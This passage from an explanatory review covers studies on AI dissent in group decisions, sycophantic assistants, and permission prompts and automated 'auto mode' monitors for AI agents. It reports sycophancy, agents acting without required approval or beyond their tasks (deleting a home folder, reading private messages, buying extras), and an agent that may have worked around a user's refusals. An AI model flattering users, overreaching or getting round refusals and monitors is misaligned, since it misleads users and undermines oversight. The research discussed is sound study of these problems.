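An AI system might also make it easier for people to voice their own disagreement. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, set up 24 groups in which three people played senior staff and one played a junior. Each group had to choose a team leader or a contractor. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one, and the junior believed the seniors' evaluation would affect their pay.

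Every group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument every eight turns. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
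| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

Juniors had a better experience when the AI made its own arguments against the majority, and a worse one when it passed on their views. One senior said in an interview, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," and some juniors watched the group dismiss their own ideas after the AI relayed them. The group seems to have taken this sincere dissent less seriously because it looked like a machine playing devil's advocate.

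Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the exact figures are uncertain. The choices had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions improved. The decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, so juniors may have felt better about the discussion without having much more influence on it.

### Assistants that agree too much

Most users are more likely to meet the opposite problem, sycophancy, in which an assistant tells them what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault 51% of the time.

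The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a dispute and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. They rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, on scales from 1 to 7.

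| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic AI's replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. This gives companies a reason to build agreeable assistants, particularly if they train their models on users' ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*, adding a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 people, and reached the same conclusion.

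The sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider their point of view. People may have become less willing to apologise partly because the conversation was less likely to remind them of the other side. However, the experiments measured people's intentions, so some may have apologised anyway. Both groups also talked to an AI, so the results can't show whether an ordinary assistant leaves people worse off than having no assistant.

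### Does sycophantic advice push people further?

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) included a group without AI. The study's 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or what tax someone owes. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes. In some conversations, the AI also had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning.

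People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to the AI. Over 80% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected them to end up further apart, which is what should happen if sycophancy leads people to more extreme choices.

| | Share of the AI's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between people who leaned opposite ways, in standard deviations |
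|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary AI | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic AI | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary AI was sycophantic, since most of its arguments supported the user, but it still reduced the gap by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, but still learn from the facts and opposing arguments. With the more sycophantic AI, nearly all of this benefit disappeared, but people did not end up further apart than they would have been without AI.

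In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary AI were more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. But closer agreement doesn't always mean a better decision. Two people who disagree about how much to give to a stranger, for example, may have no reason to compromise.

If praise makes criticism easier to accept, opposing arguments should have influenced people more in conversations where the AI also gave more supporting arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of this for either opposing arguments or objective facts. But the evidence is only correlational, because they didn't vary the two kinds of argument separately. Their analysis also counted arguments for someone's plan, which are different from compliments. A better test would give everyone the same objection and add praise for a random half.

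The two teams also seem to disagree about what users want. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Both findings can be true because Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable AI with an even more agreeable one. People may like some agreement but find more of it unhelpful. They may also want support more when they ask about an argument with a friend than about tax, because the argument affects how they see themselves.

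### Specific objections and general caution

An assistant can say "Investing is risky, so think carefully" to almost anyone, while "This company has to repay a large loan in March and has little cash" applies to only one plan and gives the user something to look up. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after conversations in which the AI gave more objective facts, but not after longer conversations or ones in which it asked more questions. These results are also correlational, but they suggest that the content of the conversation matters more than the extra time to think.

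Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, made a more direct comparison. They asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group simply reviewed their own work. A second group read steps for thinking about conflicts between the people who would use or run the site. A third group got objections to their drafts from an AI agent, each from the point of view of someone affected, such as a resident or a city employee. Students in this third group marked which objections were useful, and the agent then wrote a second set.

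Students reconsidered their designs more and made more improvements if they got the written steps or the agent than if they only reviewed their own work. The agent raised more conflicting points of view than the written steps did, and students who used it came up with more new ideas and discarded more. The general instructions helped a good deal, and the agent's specific objections seem to have added to that. The study was small, and having more ideas doesn't necessarily lead to a better website.

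General instructions may have worked here because the students had about 15 minutes set aside to use them. An ordinary user who reads "think carefully" in the middle of a task doesn't have that time, and the message doesn't specify what to think about.

### Stated uncertainty

An assistant that doesn't know whether the user is wrong can say so. The research on phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." suggests that this can reduce overreliance, but its value depends on which answers the assistant marks as uncertain.

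Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about leases and gets 10 wrong. The table compares three ways of adding "I'm not sure" to its answers.

| Answers with "I'm not sure" | Wrong answers among them | Chance that a marked answer is wrong | Chance that an unmarked answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, mostly the doubtful ones | 8 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 20, chosen at random | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| All 100 | 10 | 10% | – |

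A tenant who checks only the marked answers can catch eight of the ten mistakes in the first row, but only two in the second with the same amount of checking. In the third row, the phrase doesn't help the tenant decide which answers to check. It may make them trust every answer a little less, which reduces overreliance but increases under-reliance.

Disagreement among advisers can serve the same purpose as a statement of uncertainty. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, the AI predictions were highly accurate when all five advisers agreed, so people had good reason to trust a unanimous panel more than a divided one.

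### Disclaimers and reminders required by law

The reminder under a chatbot's text box to check its answers is like the last row of the table because it applies equally to every answer. It is also easy to miss, like the passive warning in the paper-clip experiment, although that warning at least appeared only on suspicious pages. New users may learn from a standing disclaimer that chatbots make mistakes, but it doesn't help experienced users identify which answers are wrong.

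A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies that run companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must do this at the start of a user's first conversation each day, and at least every three hours if a conversation continues. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human, and to suggest taking a break.

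These reminders are rare enough that users may not tune them out as quickly as a prompt that appears forty times a day. But they depend on how long the user has been chatting, regardless of what the conversation is about. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening might never reach the three-hour mark, while someone in the middle of a painful conversation might reach it at the worst moment.

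Critics argue that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human can hurt the people the reminder is meant to protect. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they have nobody else usually knows this already, and being told again may make them feel lonelier or stop them from talking about a problem.

Supporters can reply that a person may know a chatbot is a program but not keep this in mind, and so treat its approval as a friend's considered judgement. A child or someone with delusions may be less sure of the difference between a program and a friend. The effect of a reminder probably depends heavily on its wording and timing. One that also suggests someone to call may do less harm than one that only says "I am not human". A company could test this by randomly varying the wording and timing within what the law allows, then asking users weeks later about loneliness and contact with other people.

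### When the objection is wrong

An assistant that disagrees more often will also be wrong more often. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as a good result in their experiments, and in most everyday quarrels it probably is. But an assistant hears only one side of a conflict and may misjudge it. If it urges someone to apologise to a partner who is abusing them, it does more harm than it would by agreeing.

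People aren't very good at telling right objections from wrong ones. The clearest example comes from the groups with a single adviser in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. The table shows what people in those groups did when the adviser disagreed with their first answer.

| Task | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Ended up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% | 51% | 54% |
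| Reoffending | 36% | 27% | 49% |
| Dating | 42% | 44% | 46% |

People gave up a right answer nearly as often as they gave up a wrong one. One of the two answers had to be correct, so tossing a coin to decide whom to believe would have worked about as well. The adviser had seen the same profile, so its disagreement added no new facts, and people could check little in the reasons it gave.

Whether disagreement helps on balance depends on how often the assistant objects and how people respond. Let $w$ be the share of a user's choices that are wrong, $d$ the share of those wrong choices that the assistant objects to, and $f$ the share of right choices that it objects to. Let $g$ be the share of correct objections that the user accepts, and $b$ the share of mistaken ones. If the user has only two options, the share of right choices changes by

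$$w\,d\,g - (1-w)\,f\,b$$

In the earlier example, the assistant objects to 15 of 20 bad plans and 16 of 80 good ones. If users accept half of all objections, they drop 7.5 bad plans and 8 good ones, so the assistant does slightly more harm than good. If they accept 60% of the correct objections and 30% of the mistaken ones, they drop 9 bad plans and only 4.8 good ones.

### What makes an objection more likely to help

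An assistant can improve this balance by objecting to fewer good plans, which lowers $f$. Experiments on false alarms suggest that users would then take its objections more seriously. This is an inference, because experiments on AI dissent have not isolated the effect of selectivity. GPT-5 objected selectively in the hiring experiment, while GPT-4o objected on a schedule in the experiment with seniors and juniors, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate that effect.

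Users also need a way to tell good objections from bad ones, which widens the gap between $g$ and $b$. It should help if an objection gives them information they hadn't considered. The evidence for this is indirect. In the hiring experiment, groups shared more of their private facts about the best candidate when GPT-5 wrote to everyone (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7 without it), and they also chose better. But GPT-5 was drawing out what the members already knew, using summaries and encouragement as well as objections.

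Giving a reason that users can check should help too. Researchers have tested this for explanations but not for objections. In the maze experiments, people rejected more wrong advice when they could easily see that the AI's route ran through a wall. An objection to an investment could link to the page of the company's accounts that shows the loan.

An assistant's confidence is calibrated if it sounds sure only when it is usually right. The case for calibrated confidence rests mostly on arithmetic like that in the lease example. The results from the split panels are consistent with it, since people relied less on the majority when the advisers disagreed, but they also passed up some correct advice.

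The assistant should also be able to change its mind. Suppose it tells the investor that the company can't repay its loan, and the investor replies that the bank extended the loan last week. The assistant can look for an announcement of the extension and withdraw that objection if it finds one. It may still object to putting all the money in one company, because the extension doesn't reduce that risk.

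## What happens when an AI agent keeps asking for permission?

An assistant that objects to a plan usually gives the user a reason to reconsider, but a confirmation prompt often just names an action, such as deleting a folder, and leaves the user to work out whether anything is wrong with it. People who use agents for programming may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Two studies from August 2026 tested how well people judge them, and seem to reach different conclusions about whether software should make these judgments instead.

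### Why one task produces so many prompts

An agent works in a loop. The language model requests an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and a separate program checks the request against its rules. That program carries out the action, refuses it or shows the user a permission prompt. It then reports the result to the model, which requests the next action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a single session can go through hundreds of these cycles. An agent tidying a laptop might list the folders, compare two files, create an archive, move some photographs into it and delete the originals, and each step could produce a prompt.

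Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of six coding agents, which write and run software. Three asked before changing a file inside the user's project, and the other three didn't. Typed commands are harder to sort into safe and unsafe, because an agent can delete a file in many ways and the rules check only the command's text. Some agents run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can reach only certain files. But a sandbox can block legitimate work, such as testing a program, and the agent may then ask to rerun the same command outside it.

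A command's text may not make its effects clear either. One agent tried to delete a file named "~". On the command line, that symbol stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder instead. Someone reading the command would have needed to know this to spot the mistake.

### What agents for everyday tasks ask about

Most people will meet these prompts in personal agents rather than coding tools. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. They can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In its launch announcement, quoted in Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026), OpenAI describes Dots reading the user's connected apps in the background with tools that can't change anything. One early tester's Dot found a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and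 sent it after the tester approved. Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reports that Dots can now complete purchases for a limited number of American subscribers.

OpenAI separates reading from acting in its other products too. *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists one setting that makes ChatGPT ask before reading or changing anything in an app, and another that lets it read without asking. *Workspace agents security overview* says that agents built for companies need a person's approval before changing anything by default, though the agent's author can alter this setting. *ChatGPT agent* says the agent will ask for confirmation of "high-impact actions" and that the user must watch it on certain websites. *Introducing Operator*, about an earlier agent, gave submitting an order and sending an email as examples of actions that should need approval.

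Other companies let users approve actions in advance, with some exceptions. Users can let Claude, Anthropic's assistant, act freely on a website, but it still asks before downloading a file, entering sensitive information or granting an authorisation, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* advises users to check the recipients and content before clicking "Continue", because they may not be able to stop an action once it has started.

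Agents don't always ask when users would expect them to. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, opened Gmail without asking, and the researchers found no way to set permissions for that browser. They concluded that users often have to choose between a great many prompts and an automated reviewer they can't see or control.

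### Approving a step, a plan or a result

Users approve nearly every individual action an agent asks to take. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier, undated Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks.

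Most of the approvals may have been correct, since Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. But many users clearly didn't want to read the prompts. At some point, 62% had either switched them off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

The contrast with plans is some evidence that people take more care over one large decision than over many small ones, but plans may also need changes more often. A user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library or leaves out a feature, and rejecting it often just means asking for a better one. If 39% of plans need changes and 3% of commands do, users could be equally careful with both. Researchers could test this fairly by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for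 others. The experiment on AI plans described earlier put errors in plans, but had no group that approved the steps one by one.

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If users approve only the finished work, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task rather than only at the end.

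Approving results is safer if the user can still undo them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden harmful side effect. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The user still has to read the list of changes at the end, and a file system can't undo actions such as sending an email.

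### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

To find out how many approvals are mistakes, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user.

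| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89.0%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

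Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people doing worse as sessions get longer, which would fit the findings of habituation experiments. But repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures. If everyone had done as well as the early group, testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. Some testers may have learned to click through prompts in their own work before the study began, and others may never have read them.

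Repetition may not have caused the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned session lengths at random. People who click "yes" without reading get through more prompts, so the group with 50 or more could have contained more careless testers from the start. A test could show whether repetition is the cause by having everyone complete 50 prompts and randomly choosing who sees the command after 5 and who sees it after 50.

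The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in an environment built for the study, where deleting a database would not have destroyed their own work. In the early browser experiments, people who logged in with their own passwords ignored fewer warnings than participants did overall. Developers working on their own projects may similarly catch more than 13.6%, though they would have to catch several times that share to match the automated check.

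Anthropic published these results in the announcement that auto mode would become the default for most of its plans. It had a commercial reason to want prompts to look bad, since agents that don't stop to ask can work for longer. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but the study tested the prompts Anthropic had been using, not the best prompts anyone could design. In a response titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of the announcement's security claims.

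### A second model in place of the user

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and developers can usually reverse an edit. For other actions, the checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A quick first check errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

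When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to finish the task, or asks the user. A false alarm therefore often leads to one extra attempt by the agent and takes none of the user's time. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, auto mode would block about five of every 1,000 actions at these rates, and about one of those blocks would be correct. A user who had to approve every action would see 1,000 prompts, about one of them for a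 harmful action.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed changes to a program, hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems, and that someone who reads every prompt might be worse off with it.

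Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the tester study, these sessions involved real work. But users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have had riskier tasks. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged in each mode. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, a change that affects many people who don't write software.

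### When people supervise everyday tasks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant requested permission for 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

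One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing some and sending the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own rules |
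|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who approved each action blocked the most overreach, but their lead over the automated-review group was only about six percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Their lead over the group with rules was larger and remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for testing several comparisons. The difference between the rules and automated-review groups was not significant after that correction. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

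The rules failed mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually said yes when the agent made a request. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 were permitted by "allow" rules. Some of this caution about fixed rules was sensible, since a ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But every request for private information in the experiment was overreach, and 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask" for that category, compared with 10 who chose "never".

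Oddly, people with rules also approved more of the overreach they saw, at 67% of requests compared with 40% in the group asked to approve everything. Part of the reason may be that the most cautious people chose "never" for some requests and so didn't see them. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach in this group still went through, even after counting the requests that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already taken precautions. Yan's data can't confirm this, but all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the one that blocked the least.

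Yan added some people to the rules group after the original random assignment had finished. The results were similar without them, though that left only 16 people in the rules group.

### What could reconcile the two studies

The findings disagree partly because the studies used different kinds of automated review. Anthropic's check blocks the actions it flags, while Yan's sent them to the user. Yan's reviewing model flagged all seven overreach actions, and people then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. Yan's experiment is therefore poor evidence against automated review, but it shows how much protection can be lost when a person makes the final decision.

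People still did much better in Yan's experiment, where they refused about 60% of overreach when asked to approve each action, than in Anthropic's test, where testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Danger can't explain this gap, because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to refuse than a $12 insurance policy the user might want. Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment may not have been mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of the people asked in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

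The number of prompts probably matters more. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions in about 11 minutes, and seven of the 18 requests were overreach, so they soon had reason to expect more. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, while coding agents often show commands that take some expertise to read. Yan's participants had also answered questions beforehand about which actions an assistant should take, which may have made them more alert.

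Neither study separates these explanations. An experiment could, by giving everyone the same actions and randomly varying the wording of the prompts and how many harmless ones come first. Designers could rely on people for more decisions if plain wording kept them at 60% after fifty prompts, but better wording would not be enough if everyone fell towards 5%.

### Showing more of what the action will do

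Some permission requests look harmless because they leave out what the agent did earlier. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

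Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on requests like this. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 people to each screen. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The first screen described the action briefly, and the second added exact details such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth connected the same facts as the third to state the consequence, for example that the attachment contained full invoices.

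| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the fourth screen as with the first, but they took twice as long and refused slightly more legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of reorganising them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating the consequence made no difference for requests whose danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people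 approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

The drawbacks would look much larger if unsafe requests were rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe, and people respond to each screen as they did in this study. With the fourth screen, they would refuse about three more unsafe requests than with the first, but also about 58 more legitimate ones, and they would spend roughly four and a half more hours deciding. That could be well worthwhile for bank transfers, but hardly for renaming files. People would probably also read less carefully if 99% of requests were safe, so the benefit might be even smaller.

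The volunteers always saw accurate statements. In real use, software would have to write them, and the researchers' monitoring program detected 89% of 120 test violations. Users who had learned to rely on the statements might not check the log when a statement left something out. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the events behind it and recommend testing whether people notice deliberately wrong statements.

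### What software practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's test suggests that some people who think they read carefully would still miss a dangerous command.

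The interviews suggest that tiredness and habit are only part of the problem. One person complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected, so someone who approves 97% of prompts may still be paying attention to a few of them.

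Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from past approvals. If someone approved forty deletions because they were rushing to meet a deadline, an agent that treats those approvals as a preference will carry out the forty-first without asking.

A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or got round the refusal. Auto mode instructs the agent to look for a safer path without trying to get round a block, but a user who clicks "no" may be rejecting one action or the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose which they mean, for example "don't read my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password".

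### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond inattention, because "oversight degrades the overseer". To catch an agent's mistake, a person needs to know how to do the task and follow what the agent is doing. Someone who only approves actions gets little practice at the task and gradually loses track of the agent's work. Failures may be rare, and they often require the most skill to spot, so the person is least prepared when that skill is most needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

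They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and the company counts each approval as a success, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and give users less reason to check their work. Users would then check it even less.

The parts of this argument are better supported than the whole. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, studies of people who use AI for writing and other work, and developers' own accounts of losing focus. They don't report an experiment showing that months of overseeing an agent make someone worse at it. Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with their view, but it happened within a session, so it may reflect boredom that goes away overnight rather than lost skill. Breaks would help with boredom,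 but people who are losing a skill need to practise it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, along with planted errors, explicit checks before consequential actions, and reviewing related changes in one batch.

They answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Anthropic's data suggest that users are already adapting, but many have done so by switching off the permission prompts.

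Another objection is that better explanations, logs and screens will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that no screen can make up for hours of continuous approving or for an overseer who doesn't understand the work. The approval-screen study gives both sides some support. Better screens prevented many unsafe approvals, but even in short sessions, people using the best screen approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

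The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws and safety rules require oversight now, and that training on human ratings works badly if the raters have stopped paying attention. Auto mode is the basis for a more practical version of the objection, because an automated check can replace most prompts even if the agent isn't perfectly reliable. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement.

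Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on. Those users will see fewer routine prompts, which will tire them less but also give them less practice at reading commands. Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues have measured which effect is larger.

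## When should an assistant interrupt, and how can its designers check the result?

Users who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully, but designers then have to choose which prompts to keep. The rule below shows one way to choose. It is an illustration, not a tested formula. An assistant should interrupt before an action when

$$p \times h \times L > (1-p) \times f \times B + c + k$$

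The left-hand side is the average loss that the interruption prevents. Here $p$ is the chance that the action is a mistake, $h$ the chance that the user then catches it, and $L$ the loss avoided. The right-hand side is what the interruption costs. If the action is a good one, the user may still drop it, with chance $f$, and give up its value $B$. The time cost is $c$, and $k$ is the harm to the user's attention for later warnings. (The letters $h$ and $f$ had other meanings in earlier formulas.)

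The user's own threshold for heeding a warning leaves out $h$ and $k$ because someone already reading a warning can take both for granted. A designer has to account for them, since an unread prompt prevents nothing and still makes the next one easier to ignore.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 2 of them harmful. If it prompts on all 200 and the user catches 10% of the harmful ones, the prompts stop 0.2 harmful actions a day. Now suppose software flags 10 actions a day, which include 1.6 of the harmful ones on average, and the agent prompts only on those. If the user catches 60% of the harmful actions among them, the prompts stop 0.96 a day, nearly five times as many. Flagging stops more harmful actions whenever

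$$1.6 \times h > 0.2, \quad \text{or} \quad h > 12.5\%$$

The user would have 190 fewer prompts to answer and would need to be only slightly more careful than before. But the result depends heavily on the detector. If the 10 flagged actions included only 0.4 of the harmful ones, the user would have to catch more than half of those.

All these inputs are assumed. The 10% is close to what testers managed in Anthropic's planted-command study, and the 60% is close to what people managed in Yan's study of everyday tasks. The 60% may be too hopeful here, because 84% of the flagged actions in this example are harmless, while dangerous requests were much more common in Yan's study. Even at 60%, about one harmful action a day still goes through.

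To apply the whole rule, suppose also that a harmful action takes an hour to repair and a good one is worth ten minutes.

| | Prompt on everything | Prompt on flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is harmful ($p$) | 1% | 16% |
| Chance that the user catches it ($h$) | 10% | 60% |
| Average loss prevented per prompt | 4 s | 346 s |
| Chance that the user drops a good action ($f$) | 1% | 5% |
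| Average value lost per prompt | 6 s | 25 s |
| Time per prompt ($c$) | 3 s | 15 s |

Prompting on every action fails the test even if it doesn't harm users' attention, but prompting only on flagged actions passes if $k$ is below about five minutes.

$k$ is hard to estimate. In the app-store experiment, each warning with a fixed design lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. If one prompt had the same effect here, the catch rate would fall from 60% to about 59.3%. The user would lose about 37 seconds if attention recovered after a day, but over six minutes if the effect lasted ten days, enough to make the prompt a mistake. Varying the prompt's appearance might reduce $k$, since varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in that experiment.

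A designer can also solve the rule for $p$ to find out how suspicious an action must be before the agent asks:

$$p > \frac{f B + c + k}{h L + f B}$$

With the figures for flagged actions and a $k$ of 37 seconds, the threshold is about 4%.

### Undo instead of asking

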